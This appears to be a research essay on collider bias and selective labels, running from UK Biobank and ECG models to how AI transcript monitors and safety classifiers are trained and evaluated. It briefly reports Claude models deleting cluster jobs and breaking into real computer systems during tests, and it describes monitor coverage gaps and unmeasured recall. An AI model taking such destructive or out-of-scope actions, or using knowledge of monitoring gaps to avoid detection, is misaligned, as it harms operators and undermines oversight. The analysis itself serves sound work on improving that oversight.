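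van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, compared the volunteers with people of the same ages and areas in the 2011 census, which had a response rate of 95%. They looked at 21 associations between pairs of characteristics, and all 21 differed. In the census, people in poor health were 50 percentage points less likely to have paid work than other people. In UK Biobank the gap was 30 points. People born before 1950 were about five points more likely than younger people to report poor health in the census, but about half a point less likely in UK Biobank. Presumably old people in poor health were especially unlikely to travel to an assessment centre.

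To correct this, van Alten and colleagues estimated each volunteer's chance of taking part from characteristics that the census also records, then weighted each volunteer by one divided by that chance (inverse-probability weighting). For associations between yes-or-no characteristics, this removed 87% of the bias on average. Part of that reduction came from building the weights with the same characteristics that appeared in the associations. When the researchers left both characteristics in an association out of the weights, weighting still removed about 69% of the bias.

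Weighting reduces precision because a few volunteers with large weights represent many absent people. After weighting, UK Biobank provided about as much information as a representative sample a third of its size. Weighting also changed a result that could not be checked against the census. The death rate among people who did no physical activity was 1.34 times that of very active people before weighting and 2.03 times after.

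Batty, Gale and colleagues (2020) reached a much more reassuring conclusion in *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank*. They compared UK Biobank with 18 English and Scottish health surveys, in which 68% of people responded on average, and followed both groups through national death records. Having ever smoked multiplied the rate of death from cardiovascular disease by 2.04 in UK Biobank and by 1.99 in the surveys. The associations for the other known risk factors were also in the same direction in both, with some modest differences in strength.

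The two findings are largely compatible. A person's health and work can both affect whether they volunteer, so collider bias can distort the association between them. A death years later cannot affect who volunteered, and is connected to volunteering only through earlier health and circumstances. Van Alten and colleagues found that weighting made little difference to most associations between lifestyle and death, with physical activity the exception. They also object that the health surveys used as a benchmark missed about a third of the people invited.

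Men and women should carry the same gene variants at the same rates outside the sex chromosomes, so genetic data can be checked for selection bias by testing whether sex appears heritable through the other chromosomes. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* points out that it does appear partly heritable in datasets that people actively join, but not in datasets that enrol them more passively. This is probably because some variants affect willingness to take part differently in men and women.

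In *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023) estimated this false heritability at 2.1% in UK Biobank. Weighting reduced the estimate to 1.2%, which was not distinguishable from zero, but also made it less precise. Across 19 traits, mostly to do with health and behaviour, weighting changed the size of about 42% of the 1,690 strongest genetic associations by a fifth or more, but gave no evidence that any had the wrong direction.

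### The obesity paradox

Among people who already have heart failure, diabetes or certain other diseases, obese patients often seem to live longer. Collider bias is a popular explanation for this "obesity paradox". Obesity causes diabetes, but so do other things, some of which may be deadlier. A diabetic who isn't obese probably has one of those other causes, so obesity can look protective in a study that includes only diabetics.

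Sperrin, Candlish and colleagues (2016), in *Collider Bias Is Only a Partial Explanation for the Obesity Paradox*, asked how strong the causes would have to be for collider bias to make obesity look protective among diabetics. In their model, obesity and a hidden factor both raise the odds of diabetes, and the hidden factor also raises the odds of death. If obesity has no effect on death among diabetics and each of the three other effects multiplies the odds by 2.7, obesity appears to lower a diabetic's odds of dying by only about 5%. If obesity itself multiplies the odds of death by 2.7, the other three effects must each be about twentyfold for obesity to look even slightly protective. Sperrin and colleagues argue that researchers would be unlikely to overlook a hidden factor that strong.

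Banack and Kaufman studied the same question and judged a reversal plausible. According to the review *The Obesity Paradox in Cancer*, they showed that restricting a study to patients can strengthen confounding by smoking. Thin people smoke more, and this link is stronger among patients. This is a fair objection to a model that assumes obesity and the hidden factor start out independent. But Sperrin and colleagues note that Banack and Kaufman's reversal also needs strong relationships, and that some studies find a similar protective effect in the general population, where people are not selected for having a disease.

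*Exploring the association between BMI and mortality in Australian women and men* found higher mortality among obese people in its cohort overall, and no protective effect of obesity among those with diabetes. The difference between diabetics and others could easily have been due to chance, and the sample was too small to attribute anything to collider bias. Collider bias probably contributes to the obesity paradox, but the case that it explains the whole paradox is weak. Other possible causes include earlier diagnosis of obese people and weight loss caused by severe illness.

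### Heart models trained on catheterised patients

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies a close medical equivalent of a safety classifier trained on flagged transcripts. It looks at acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. The syndrome includes heart attacks and unstable angina, in which the muscle is short of blood but blood tests show no lasting damage. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by cardiac catheterisation, in which they thread a thin tube to the arteries of the heart and look for blockages. Without this procedure, the hospital has no definite label.

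The researchers took three existing models of electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, and trained them further on 2,437 emergency visits by patients who had catheterisation within ten days. The models had to predict from the ECG alone whether the patient would get a stent or bypass surgery, which indicates that doctors found a blockage worth treating. They then applied the models to 65,854 visits in which the patient had neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

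The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has 0.5. Among catheterised patients, the three models had AUROCs between 0.740 and 0.770. Untested patients had no catheterisation results, so the researchers checked for major cardiovascular events within 30 days instead. The models' AUROCs for these events were 0.478, 0.422 and 0.381. An AUROC of 0.381 means that the patient who went on to have an event got the lower score in about 62% of pairs.

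The proposed explanation is that doctors decide on catheterisation partly from the ECG and partly from symptoms and blood tests that the models never receive. An alarming ECG may be enough for a patient to have the procedure, but a patient with a normal ECG usually has it only if something else worries the doctor, and that worry is often justified. A normal ECG can therefore become a sign of disease among catheterised patients.

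Schubert and colleagues split the disease into a part that shows on the ECG and a hidden part, and apply the selection ratio to the hidden part. Selection multiplies the odds of hidden disease by a(x)/b(x) among tested patients and by (1 − a(x))/(1 − b(x)) among untested ones, so the odds move in opposite directions in the two groups.

In the simulation, the strength of the ECG signal runs from 0 to 1. Among people without hidden disease, the chance of visible disease rises from 5% to 35% as the signal gets stronger. Hidden disease is unrelated to the ECG, but 90% of people with hidden disease show some other clinical sign, compared with 10% of people without it. Doctors test 90% of people who have this sign. Among people who don't, they test between 5% and 90%, depending on the ECG signal.

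With the faintest ECG signal, testing then reaches 81.5% of people with hidden disease and 13.5% of people without it, a ratio of 6. With the strongest signal it reaches 90% of both groups, a ratio of 1. In the version where hidden disease accounts for 70% of all cases, the share of people with either form of disease is:

| | Faintest ECG signal | Strongest ECG signal |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 35% | 56% |
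| Tested | 75% | 56% |
| Untested | 14% | 56% |

A model that learned the tested row perfectly would rank the untested patients worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.38. The researchers computed this from exact probabilities, so more data could not have helped. When they mixed this testing rule with random testing, the model's AUROC fell below 0.5 once the targeted rule had a weight of about 60%. Under fully targeted testing, it fell below 0.5 once hidden disease made up 35–40% of cases. A model trained to predict only the visible disease stayed above 0.5 throughout.

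Weights based on the ECG alone left the AUROC at 0.378. Weights that also used the hidden clinical sign raised it to 0.638, even though the model still received only the ECG. The simulation was designed to be a strong case, with hidden disease affecting nearly a third of all patients, so it shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often to expect one.

The researchers then looked for the same pattern in real diagnoses. They trained separate models on a cohort of 18,909 patients from Chongqing, all of whom had undergone catheterisation, and applied them to the emergency patients. Heart attacks that completely block an artery, and a type called STEMI that doctors define by its ECG pattern, are visible to the models. NSTEMI, another type of heart attack, and unstable angina can both occur with a normal ECG. The AUROCs were:

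| Diagnosis the model learned | That diagnosis, Chongqing | Later events, catheterised | Later events, untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked artery | 0.866 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| STEMI | 0.908 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| NSTEMI | 0.737 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.402 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.573 | 0.517 |

Among untested patients, 34.3% of those in the lowest tenth of unstable-angina scores had an event, compared with 5.7% of those in the highest tenth. The model for any acute coronary syndrome was nearly useless because risk was high at both ends of its range.

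The table fits the theory, but the unstable-angina result has another plausible explanation. In the Chongqing data, patients with heart attacks mostly counted as negative examples of unstable angina, so a model could do well by giving low scores to ECGs that look like heart attacks. Such a model would rank later events backwards in any group of patients. Consistent with this, the model already scored below 0.5 among catheterised patients, and in the Chongqing test data it ranked acute coronary syndrome as a whole slightly backwards (0.462). Selection may have worsened the inversion without being its only cause.

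The outcome used for untested patients is also a rough substitute. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that a missed case need not lead to an event within 30 days, and that events happen for other reasons. Some untested patients may have been too frail for catheterisation and died of something a stent could not fix. A model that gave them low scores could be right about their arteries and still count as wrong. All three original models also scored below 0.5 for death from any cause, but that could reflect either collider bias or the imperfect outcome. Because the models were tested on stents and bypasses in catheterised patients, part of the drop may come from the change of outcome. The study makes a good case that a model can look accurate on selected patients and be misleading on the rest, but it doesn't show how much of the failure is due to collider bias.

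Similarly, if reviewers opened innocuous-looking chats only after a user complained, innocuous text would be a warning sign among reviewed chats, even though it would be reassuring elsewhere.

### When the bias is large

The size of collider bias depends heavily on how directly the exposure and the outcome affect the collider. *Collider stratification bias II* (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2003 analysis by Greenland that compared collider bias with confounding. When the exposure and the outcome both affect the collider directly, collider bias can be about as large as confounding. It tends to be smaller when either one is connected to the collider only through a shared cause. When both are connected only in this way, the bias is typically under 5%, though it can reach 10–25% when causes interact or are very common.

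The strength of the links between variables limits how large collider bias can be. Suppose an exposure affects selection, and a hidden factor affects both selection and the outcome. Let r be the risk ratio between the hidden factor and selection, and t the risk ratio between the hidden factor and the outcome. Smith and VanderWeele proved that selection can inflate the observed risk ratio between the exposure and the outcome by at most a factor of r·t/(r + t − 1) for exposed people, multiplied by the same expression for unexposed people. This maximum is 1.8 if all the risk ratios are 2, and 5.2 if they are all 4. The actual bias is often far below the maximum, especially when the hidden factor is rare.

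The bias may be negligible when the exposure does not lead to selection, as Kraus argued for smoking and hospital admission. In *Berkson's bias and its control in epidemiologic studies*, Walter (1980) extended this to cases where the exposure and the disease are already associated in the population. Even strong effects on selection cancel out if they multiply. In the heart simulation, they would have multiplied only if the selection ratio had been the same for every ECG, but it fell from 6 at weak signals to 1 at strong ones.

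A high selection rate also limits the bias. If every combination of causes has at least an 80% chance of selection, the selection factor must lie between 0.64 and 1.56. This bound doesn't apply to UK Biobank, which enrolled 5.5% of the people it invited, or to a company whose reviewers open one transcript in ten thousand.

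## Reviewing only the transcripts a monitor flags

A developer may use reviewers' verdicts on flagged transcripts to train a classifier for all traffic, or to estimate how much harm the monitor catches. Both uses can produce badly wrong results even if every verdict is correct.

### How transcripts reach a reviewer

In an alignment risk update from April 2026, Anthropic describes two monitors, both Claude models, that read transcripts of its own staff's use of its models after the fact. One reads only the model's output, including its reasoning. For most internal users, it covers all output from the most common agent scaffolds (programs that let a model use tools and work through long tasks) and 5% of other output that shows signs of tool use. The other monitor also reads the prompts. It covers 25% of the exchanges in which an agent on a common scaffold takes an action, 0.2% of other internal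 traffic with signs of tool use, 0.02% of all traffic, and everything the output-only monitor flags.

Each monitor flags about 1% of the internal traffic it reads. A follow-up filter discards 95% of the flags from the monitor that reads prompts, and software summarises what is left. Researchers then read around 50 transcripts a week.

The filter looks mainly for behaviour that could lead to a catastrophe. Claude Mythos Preview twice mistakenly deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitoring flagged both incidents, but neither reached the researchers, probably because of the filter's priorities. Anthropic also regularly changes the filter without checking the effect on recall, the share of harmful transcripts that the system catches. So if researchers see fewer incidents, the model may have improved or the filter may have become stricter.

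Some of Anthropic's review doesn't depend on flags. To check the automated scoring of training runs and behavioural tests, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts. They chose "a substantial minority" of these by random sampling, text searches or other methods that didn't use the models' scores, and did not see many important misses. This is reassuring, but the update doesn't give the number of random transcripts or the number of misses, so an outsider can't calculate a miss rate. It also doesn't say how many verdicts became training examples. Anthropic removed its description of known coverage gaps from the public version to keep it out of search results and future training data.

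Monitors can't flag transcripts they never receive. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on a later Anthropic document, describes an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task. One of its sub-agents deleted a large number of jobs, and people found out because the jobs were gone.

Tests of new models also had thin coverage. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran only automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterward. Some of these tests went wrong, and Claude models broke into real computer systems. According to a letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress, the earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began going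 through its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed flags on faulty training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use too long. The example below assumes that reviewers never make such mistakes, so all its errors come from selection.

### Two ways to train on the verdicts

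Suppose a company has 1,000,000 transcripts. Of these, 1% are harmful and 5% contain alarming words, and the two are independent. The monitor is most likely to flag a transcript that is harmful and contains alarming words, but it also flags many harmless transcripts that contain them:

| | Transcripts | Chance of a flag | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 500 | 95% | 475 |
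| Harmless, with alarming words | 49,500 | 60% | 29,700 |
| Harmful, without them | 9,500 | 50% | 4,750 |
| Harmless, without them | 940,500 | 1% | 9,405 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 4.4% | 44,330 |

Reviewers read all 44,330 flagged transcripts. They find harm in 475 of the 30,175 with alarming words (1.6%) and in 4,750 of the 14,155 without them (34%). If the company trains a classifier to predict these verdicts from the presence of alarming words, the classifier learns to associate the words with safety. It assigns a 34% chance of harm to every transcript without them, although these transcripts make up 95% of the traffic and only 1% of them are harmful.

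The same classifier would be useful as a follow-up filter, because its percentages are correct for flagged transcripts. If the company discarded the flagged transcripts that contain alarming words, it would cut review work by 68% and lose only 9% of the harmful transcripts the monitor had caught.

A developer who wants training data that represent all traffic might add the 955,670 unflagged transcripts and label them harmless. This looks safe, since 99.5% of the added labels are correct. But the remaining 0.5% amount to 4,775 harmful transcripts, nearly half of all those in the traffic. In the combined data, 475 of the 50,000 transcripts with alarming words carry the label "harmful", as do 4,750 of the 950,000 without them. Alarming words now seem to nearly double the risk:

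| Training labels | Apparent risk with alarming words | Apparent risk without them |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels for all traffic | 1% | 1% |
| Verdicts on flagged transcripts only | 1.6% | 34% |
| Verdicts, with unreviewed transcripts labelled harmless | 0.95% | 0.5% |

### Why the words look safe in one dataset and dangerous in the other

If the company trains only on flagged transcripts, the result depends on the selection ratio from earlier, which is how often the monitor flags harmful transcripts relative to harmless ones. The ratio is 95/60, or about 1.6, for transcripts with alarming words and 50/1, or 50, for transcripts without them. A flag is therefore much stronger evidence of harm when there are no alarming words to explain it.

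False alarms no longer affect the labels once the company labels all unreviewed transcripts harmless. A harmless transcript then gets the right label whether or not the monitor flags it, and the only wrong labels are on harmful transcripts that the monitor missed. The monitor misses 5% of the harmful transcripts with alarming words and 50% of those without them. The apparent risk is the true risk multiplied by the share caught, which is 1% × 0.95 = 0.95% for transcripts with alarming words and 1% × 0.5 = 0.5% for those without.

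The two errors don't have to be in opposite directions. If the monitor caught half of all harmful transcripts whether or not they contained alarming words, labelling unreviewed transcripts harmless would halve every risk estimate but leave the words looking neutral. Training only on flagged transcripts would still make the words look reassuring, as long as they made false alarms more likely.

As explained earlier, a classifier that received everything the monitor used would not learn from the flagged transcripts that alarming words signal safety. Suppose the monitor reacts to both alarming words and working instructions, and that the instructions appear in 90% of harmful transcripts and 1% of harmless ones, whether or not alarming words are present. We can then choose flag rates for the four combinations of words and instructions that exactly reproduce the flag rates in the table above.

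Among flagged transcripts with instructions, 48% are then harmful, whether or not they contain alarming words. Among those without instructions, 0.1% are harmful, again regardless of alarming words. Both rates are also correct for all traffic, flagged or not.

Reading the full text doesn't help with the other error, labeling unreviewed transcripts harmless. With those labels, transcripts with instructions have an apparent risk of 47% when they contain alarming words and 26% when they don't. The classifier learns the true risk multiplied by the chance of a flag, so it partly imitates the monitor. More data of the same kind would only make it imitate the monitor more closely.

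*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes a more cautious way to fill in missing labels, using cases where experts consistently make the same decision. This seems sensible when there is good reason to trust the experts. It is riskier with an automated monitor, which may consistently fail to flag a certain kind of harmful transcript.

Retraining can entrench the problem if the new classifier becomes the next monitor. A monitor that has learned to rely on alarming words sends reviewers more transcripts with those words and fewer without them, so harmful transcripts without alarming words become even rarer among the company's positive examples. Insurers face a similar risk because they can establish fraud only in the claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) studies insurers that keep updating their models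 as new claims arrive, and warns that learning can become inconsistent, meaning that the estimates may not approach the truth however much data comes in.

### Misses that reviewers never see

Reviewers can measure the monitor's precision, the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful. Here it is 5,225 out of 44,330, or 12%. They can't measure its recall, the share of harmful transcripts that it flags, because they don't see the ones it missed. The monitor caught 5,225 of the 10,000 harmful transcripts, but it would appear to have caught all of them if reviewers counted only the ones they found.

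Medical researchers call this verification bias. It arises when the patients who get a definitive diagnosis are not typical of everyone who took the test being studied. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains it with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so little is known about how many men below the threshold have cancer. If researchers counted only the men who had a biopsy, the test would seem to miss very few cancers.

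The mistake has been common in medicine. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg examined 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26% had verification bias that their authors had not recognised. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

Schubert and colleagues found that their electrocardiogram models did well on catheterised patients but worse than chance on the rest. They point out that verification bias is closely related to what machine-learning researchers call selective labels. In both, an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

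The same problem occurs in research on AI systems. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tests a system that checks AI-written answers for false claims. Experts confirmed 59 false claims, all in answers to questions that the system had flagged at some point. A recall figure based on those 59 leaves out false claims in answers that the system always accepted. The researchers recognised this and also had experts examine some of the accepted claims.

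A related mistake is to divide by the wrong total when calculating a false negative rate, which is the share of true cases that a test misses. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), a language model searched AI agents' posts for personal information about the agents' owners. Annotators then read 361 randomly chosen posts in which the model had found none, and they found six misses. The paper reports a false negative rate of 6/361, or 1.7%, but this is the share of unflagged posts that contain personal information. The same calculation would give the monitor in the example above a false negative rate of 0.5%, although it misses 48% of harmful transcripts.

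An investigation at Anthropic shows how much can depend on a monitor's unmeasured recall. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's bioweapon filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors had about 133 million exchanges with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic later had a Claude model search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's teams or from red-teaming.

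Staff read those 62, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is good evidence about the flagged transcripts, but the conclusion about the other exchanges depends on how often the model fails to flag misuse. The Next Web mentions no check of transcripts the model didn't flag. Anthropic had other reasons for thinking the risk was low, including that most of the conversations were short.

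### The Begg-Greenes correction

In 1983, Begg and Greenes proposed a correction for verification bias. The correction requires definitive results for at least some people who tested negative. To apply it to AI oversight, reviewers must read some unflagged transcripts.

Let T = 1 if the monitor flags a transcript and T = 0 if it doesn't. As before, Y = 1 means that the transcript is harmful, and here S = 1 means that people reviewed it. By Bayes' rule:

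recall = P(T = 1 | Y = 1) = P(T = 1) · P(Y = 1 | T = 1) / [P(T = 1) · P(Y = 1 | T = 1) + P(T = 0) · P(Y = 1 | T = 0)]

The numerator is the share of all traffic that is both harmful and flagged. The denominator adds the share that is harmful and unflagged. The company can get P(T = 1) and P(T = 0) from its logs, but it knows the rates of harm only among reviewed transcripts. The correction assumes that these rates also hold for unreviewed transcripts with the same flag status:

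P(Y = 1 | T, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | T)

Among flagged transcripts, reviewed and unreviewed ones are equally likely to be harmful, and the same is true among unflagged transcripts. The company can therefore put the rates from reviewed transcripts into the formula.

Suppose reviewers read all the flagged transcripts in the example and 2,000 random unflagged ones, and find that ten of the 2,000 are harmful. If the company pooled all the reviewed transcripts, recall would appear to be 5,225/5,235, or 99.8%. The correction applies the rate of 10 in 2,000 to all 955,670 unflagged transcripts, which gives about 4,778 misses. The estimated recall is then 5,225/(5,225 + 4,778), or 52%, which is correct. If reviewers had read no unflagged transcripts, the rate would be 0/0 and the formula would give no answer.

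The assumption fails if people pick unflagged transcripts because they suspect harm. Suppose the 2,000 transcripts came from user complaints and 20% were harmful. The correction would apply that 20% rate to all unflagged traffic and estimate recall at less than 3%.

If reviewers choose transcripts by a recorded characteristic, the company can do the calculation separately for each value of that characteristic. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* does this for a breast cancer test, using medical images and clinical information as the recorded characteristics. It assumes that the disease affects who gets a definitive diagnosis only through the test result and this recorded information.

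Suppose reviewers sample 1,000 unflagged transcripts with alarming words and 1,000 without. Transcripts with these words make up half of the sample but only 2% of unflagged traffic, and they are harmful less often than the others. Pooling all 2,000 transcripts would put recall at about 63%. Estimating the misses separately for each group and adding them gives 52% again.

The numbers behind this calculation could also mislead someone training a classifier. Among unflagged transcripts, 0.13% of those with alarming words are harmful, compared with 0.51% of those without. Alarming words are therefore associated with less harm in both the flagged and unflagged groups, and a developer who analyses the groups separately might take this as confirmation. The false correlation disappears only when the developer combines the groups in their true proportions.

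Some companies run several monitors. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of the correction for patients who take up to three screening tests, where the decision to verify depends on all the results. To apply it, these companies would estimate the rate of harm for each combination of flags.

Even if the assumption holds, the correction can be unreliable. In the example, it multiplies each miss that reviewers find by about 478. If they had happened to find five harmful transcripts instead of ten, the estimated recall would have been 69%, or 42% with fifteen. Simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* showed that the corrections do not work well when there are few false negatives, as there are with a good monitor.

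### What appeals and complaints can establish

Appeals and complaints come from people who chose to speak up, so they give poor estimates of how often a system is wrong, but they can still set bounds on its errors. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper from Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) argue that each successful appeal against a removal is a mistake the platform has admitted, so there must be at least as many wrongful removals as successful appeals. They add that selection can loosen this bound but not reverse it.

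Their example is a platform that removes a million posts, aims to be wrong about no more than 3% of them, and reverses 47,000 removals after appeals. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were mistakes. If it had reversed only 10,000 removals, it might still have missed the target, because many people with good grounds for an appeal never make one.

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports that in the first half of 2026 the company banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. If the appeals were typical of all bans, about 11% of bans, or 1.2 million, would have been wrong. That estimate is probably too high, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

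The same figures suggest that at least 0.4% of the bans were wrong, but even this estimate is uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues require the reversals to concern the same set of decisions and to be judged on the original evidence. Some bans overturned in early 2026 may date from 2025, and some users may have supplied new information.

Complaints about harm that the monitor missed set an upper limit on recall in the same way. If users in the worked example reported 1,000 harmful transcripts that the monitor had not flagged, recall could be at most 5,225/6,225, or 84%. True recall is much lower, at 52%, but the company would at least know that the monitor had missed some harmful transcripts.

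### Evidence from systems in use

No published study appears to have measured whether training on flagged transcripts from a deployed AI review pipeline teaches a classifier a false correlation. The example with alarming words shows that this can happen, but its flag rates are invented. The closest evidence comes from social media content moderation and mostly concerns recall.

*Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) checked the warning labels on a random sample of 1,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Human annotators judged 27 of the posts unsafe. Bluesky had labeled six of those 27 and none of the safe posts, so its precision in the sample was 100% and its recall was 22%. With only 27 unsafe posts, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 40%, but it is clearly far below the precision.

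Bluesky's automated system caught six of the ten posts containing harms it is meant to label. Moderators caught none of the posts that needed a manual label. According to the paper, this is because moderators usually see only posts that someone has reported or the system has flagged.

Platforms can avoid this blind spot when measuring how common harmful content is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that draws a random sample, uses a language model to label it, and produces daily estimates with confidence intervals. A model helps choose the sample, but each item has a known chance of selection, so the estimates can be corrected for the model's choices. The system does not measure what a classifier learns from reviewed cases.

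*Venire* (2024) comes closer to the training problem. It presents a tool that predicts which moderation decisions would benefit from a panel of moderators. Moderators choose which cases in the queue to decide, so their logs leave out the cases they avoided. The researchers suspected that this could make the tool's predictions worse on real logs, and that a test set drawn from those logs might not reveal it. They left measuring the effect to future work.

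*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest with nearly all the relevant parts. A model scores posts that simpler filters could not settle. Posts with high scores go to human reviewers. The rest pass automatically, and people check only a sample of them. Gao and colleagues warn that naive retraining on the resulting labels can "amplify blind spots instead of fixing them".

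They therefore record each post's chance of being checked and apply inverse-probability weighting, as van Alten and colleagues did with UK Biobank. With these weights, they estimate that the deployed model misses 13.18% of the low-quality posts it scores, a slightly smaller share than the system it replaced, while passing about twice as many posts without review.

Gao and colleagues also used six months of production data to compare ways of choosing old examples for monthly retraining. If the lowest-scoring half of posts passed automatically, a model retrained on a representative random selection would miss 17.73% of low-quality posts on average. A selection that added uncertain and recent cases, while keeping the overall mix close to real traffic, reduced this to 13.29%. The choice of training examples matters in this system. But both methods were designed to keep the training data close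 to real traffic, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse a model would become if Pinterest trained it only on the posts that reviewers saw.

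## Training safety classifiers on collected incidents

In the monitoring example above, harmful and harmless transcripts went through the same filter before anyone labelled them. For many safety classifiers, though, developers gather harmful examples from user reports, keyword searches, red-teaming and past flags because harm is rare, and they often take harmless examples from elsewhere. A classifier can then score well by recognising how a text was collected, which may have nothing to do with harm.

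### How a search term becomes a sign of harm

Suppose a word occurs in 2% of harmful transcripts and 2% of harmless ones, so it carries no information about harm. A company's traffic contains 10,000 harmful transcripts, 200 with the word and 9,800 without it. A team searches for the word and finds 100 of the 200. User reports bring in 400 of the others. The company now has 500 harmful examples, and 20% of them contain the word. It draws its harmless examples at random from harmless traffic, so only 2% of those contain it. The odds ratio between the word and harm in the training data is:

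(0.20 / 0.80) / (0.02 / 0.98) ≈ 12

The true odds ratio between the harmless-looking word and harm is 1. However, the team collected 50% of the harmful transcripts containing the word and only 4% of the other harmful ones, while the word did not affect which harmless transcripts were collected. The odds ratio in the collected data is therefore about 12. This is collider bias (word → collected ← harm), and collecting more data the same way or using a classifier that reads the full text would not remove it.

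As with the doctor sentences, the error matters most for ambiguous texts. Suppose the developer adjusts the classifier so that its estimates are right for transcripts without the word. If a transcript with the word has a true 10% chance of harm, the classifier would estimate 58%. If the true chance were 0.01%, the estimate would be only about 0.12%.

In the monitoring example, alarming words looked safe among flagged transcripts because reviewers kept the monitor's false alarms as harmless examples. Here the word looks dangerous because the team discarded the harmless transcripts its search found. If the team had collected harmless transcripts with the word at the same boosted rate, 20% of its harmless examples would contain the word and the odds ratio would be 1. If it had taken all its harmless examples from the search results, every one would contain the word, and the word would look like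 a sign of safety.

### Six collections of abusive posts

Research on abusive language offers the best-documented cases. By one estimate, only 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, so researchers rarely rely on random samples. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compares six public datasets. For three, the creators started with a random sample and then raised the share of abuse, for example by adding posts from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks. For the other three, the creators searched for topics or terms that tend to attract abuse.

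Wiegand and colleagues reduced all the labels to "abusive" or "not abusive" and trained the same simple text classifier, FastText, on each dataset. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall into one score with a maximum of 100, and averaged it over the two labels. The last column below averages their results for a classifier trained on one dataset and tested on each of the other five:

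| Dataset | Source | Posts | Abusive | Collection | F1, same dataset | F1, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | 312,737 | 9.6% | Boosted random | 88.2 | 69.7 |
| Founta | Twitter | 59,357 | 14.1% | Boosted random | 87.3 | 69.4 |
| Razavi | Various | 1,525 | 31.9% | Boosted random | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Warner | Various | 3,438 | 14.3% | By topic | 71.8 | 54.9 |
| Waseem | Twitter | 16,165 | 35.3% | By topic | 80.5 | 58.4 |
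| Kumar | Facebook | 15,000 | 58.1% | By topic | 70.4 | 62.6 |

Only 44% of the abusive tweets in the Waseem dataset, which many researchers used at the time, contained a word from a list of abusive terms. The rest relied on stereotypes, sarcasm, and the like, which should be hard for a simple classifier to detect. Yet the classifier scored 80.5 on this dataset, well above its scores on the other two topic-based datasets.

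The words that best predicted abuse explain much of this. In the Founta dataset, also from Twitter, they were insults and swear words. In the Waseem dataset, the top ten included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport". The search had brought in many tweets about whether women should commentate on football, and these were often sexist. The other topic-based datasets showed similar patterns. In the Warner dataset, "Hollywood" and the broadcaster "CBS" were among the best predictors of abuse, because of an antisemitic prejudice about who controls the media. In the Kumar dataset, common Arabic names predicted abuse.

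To see what this did outside the dataset, Wiegand and colleagues applied the Waseem-trained classifier to 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It marked 70% of them as abusive, but the researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were. So at least 93% of the tweets it marked were not abusive.

They also removed 25 topic words that seemed to have no bearing on abuse, then trained and tested again within the Waseem dataset. F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7, although those words made up only about 0.2% of the vocabulary. When they removed the 17 search terms instead, F1 fell to 76.3. One search term, "WomenAgainstFeminism", predicted abuse, while another, "gamergate", predicted its absence. A search term can therefore predict either abuse or its absence, depending on what else the search returns.

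Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the Waseem dataset, and one account had written 99% of the racist ones. A classifier could therefore also do well by recognising those authors' habits and favourite subjects. Other researchers had reported good results from adding author information to their classifiers, but they had tested this only on the same dataset.

The cross-dataset scores are harder to interpret. Classifiers trained on one of the boosted random datasets and tested on another scored between 70 and 86, while the Waseem-trained classifier scored between 53 and 62 on the other datasets. But the datasets also differ in platform, subject and definition of abuse, on which annotators often disagree. The pattern isn't uniform either, since the Kumar-trained classifier lost only 8 points on average and the Kaggle-trained one lost 18. The test on football tweets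 is much better evidence of a false rule, because it directly measures performance on texts where the rule should fail.

### The same strategies within one source

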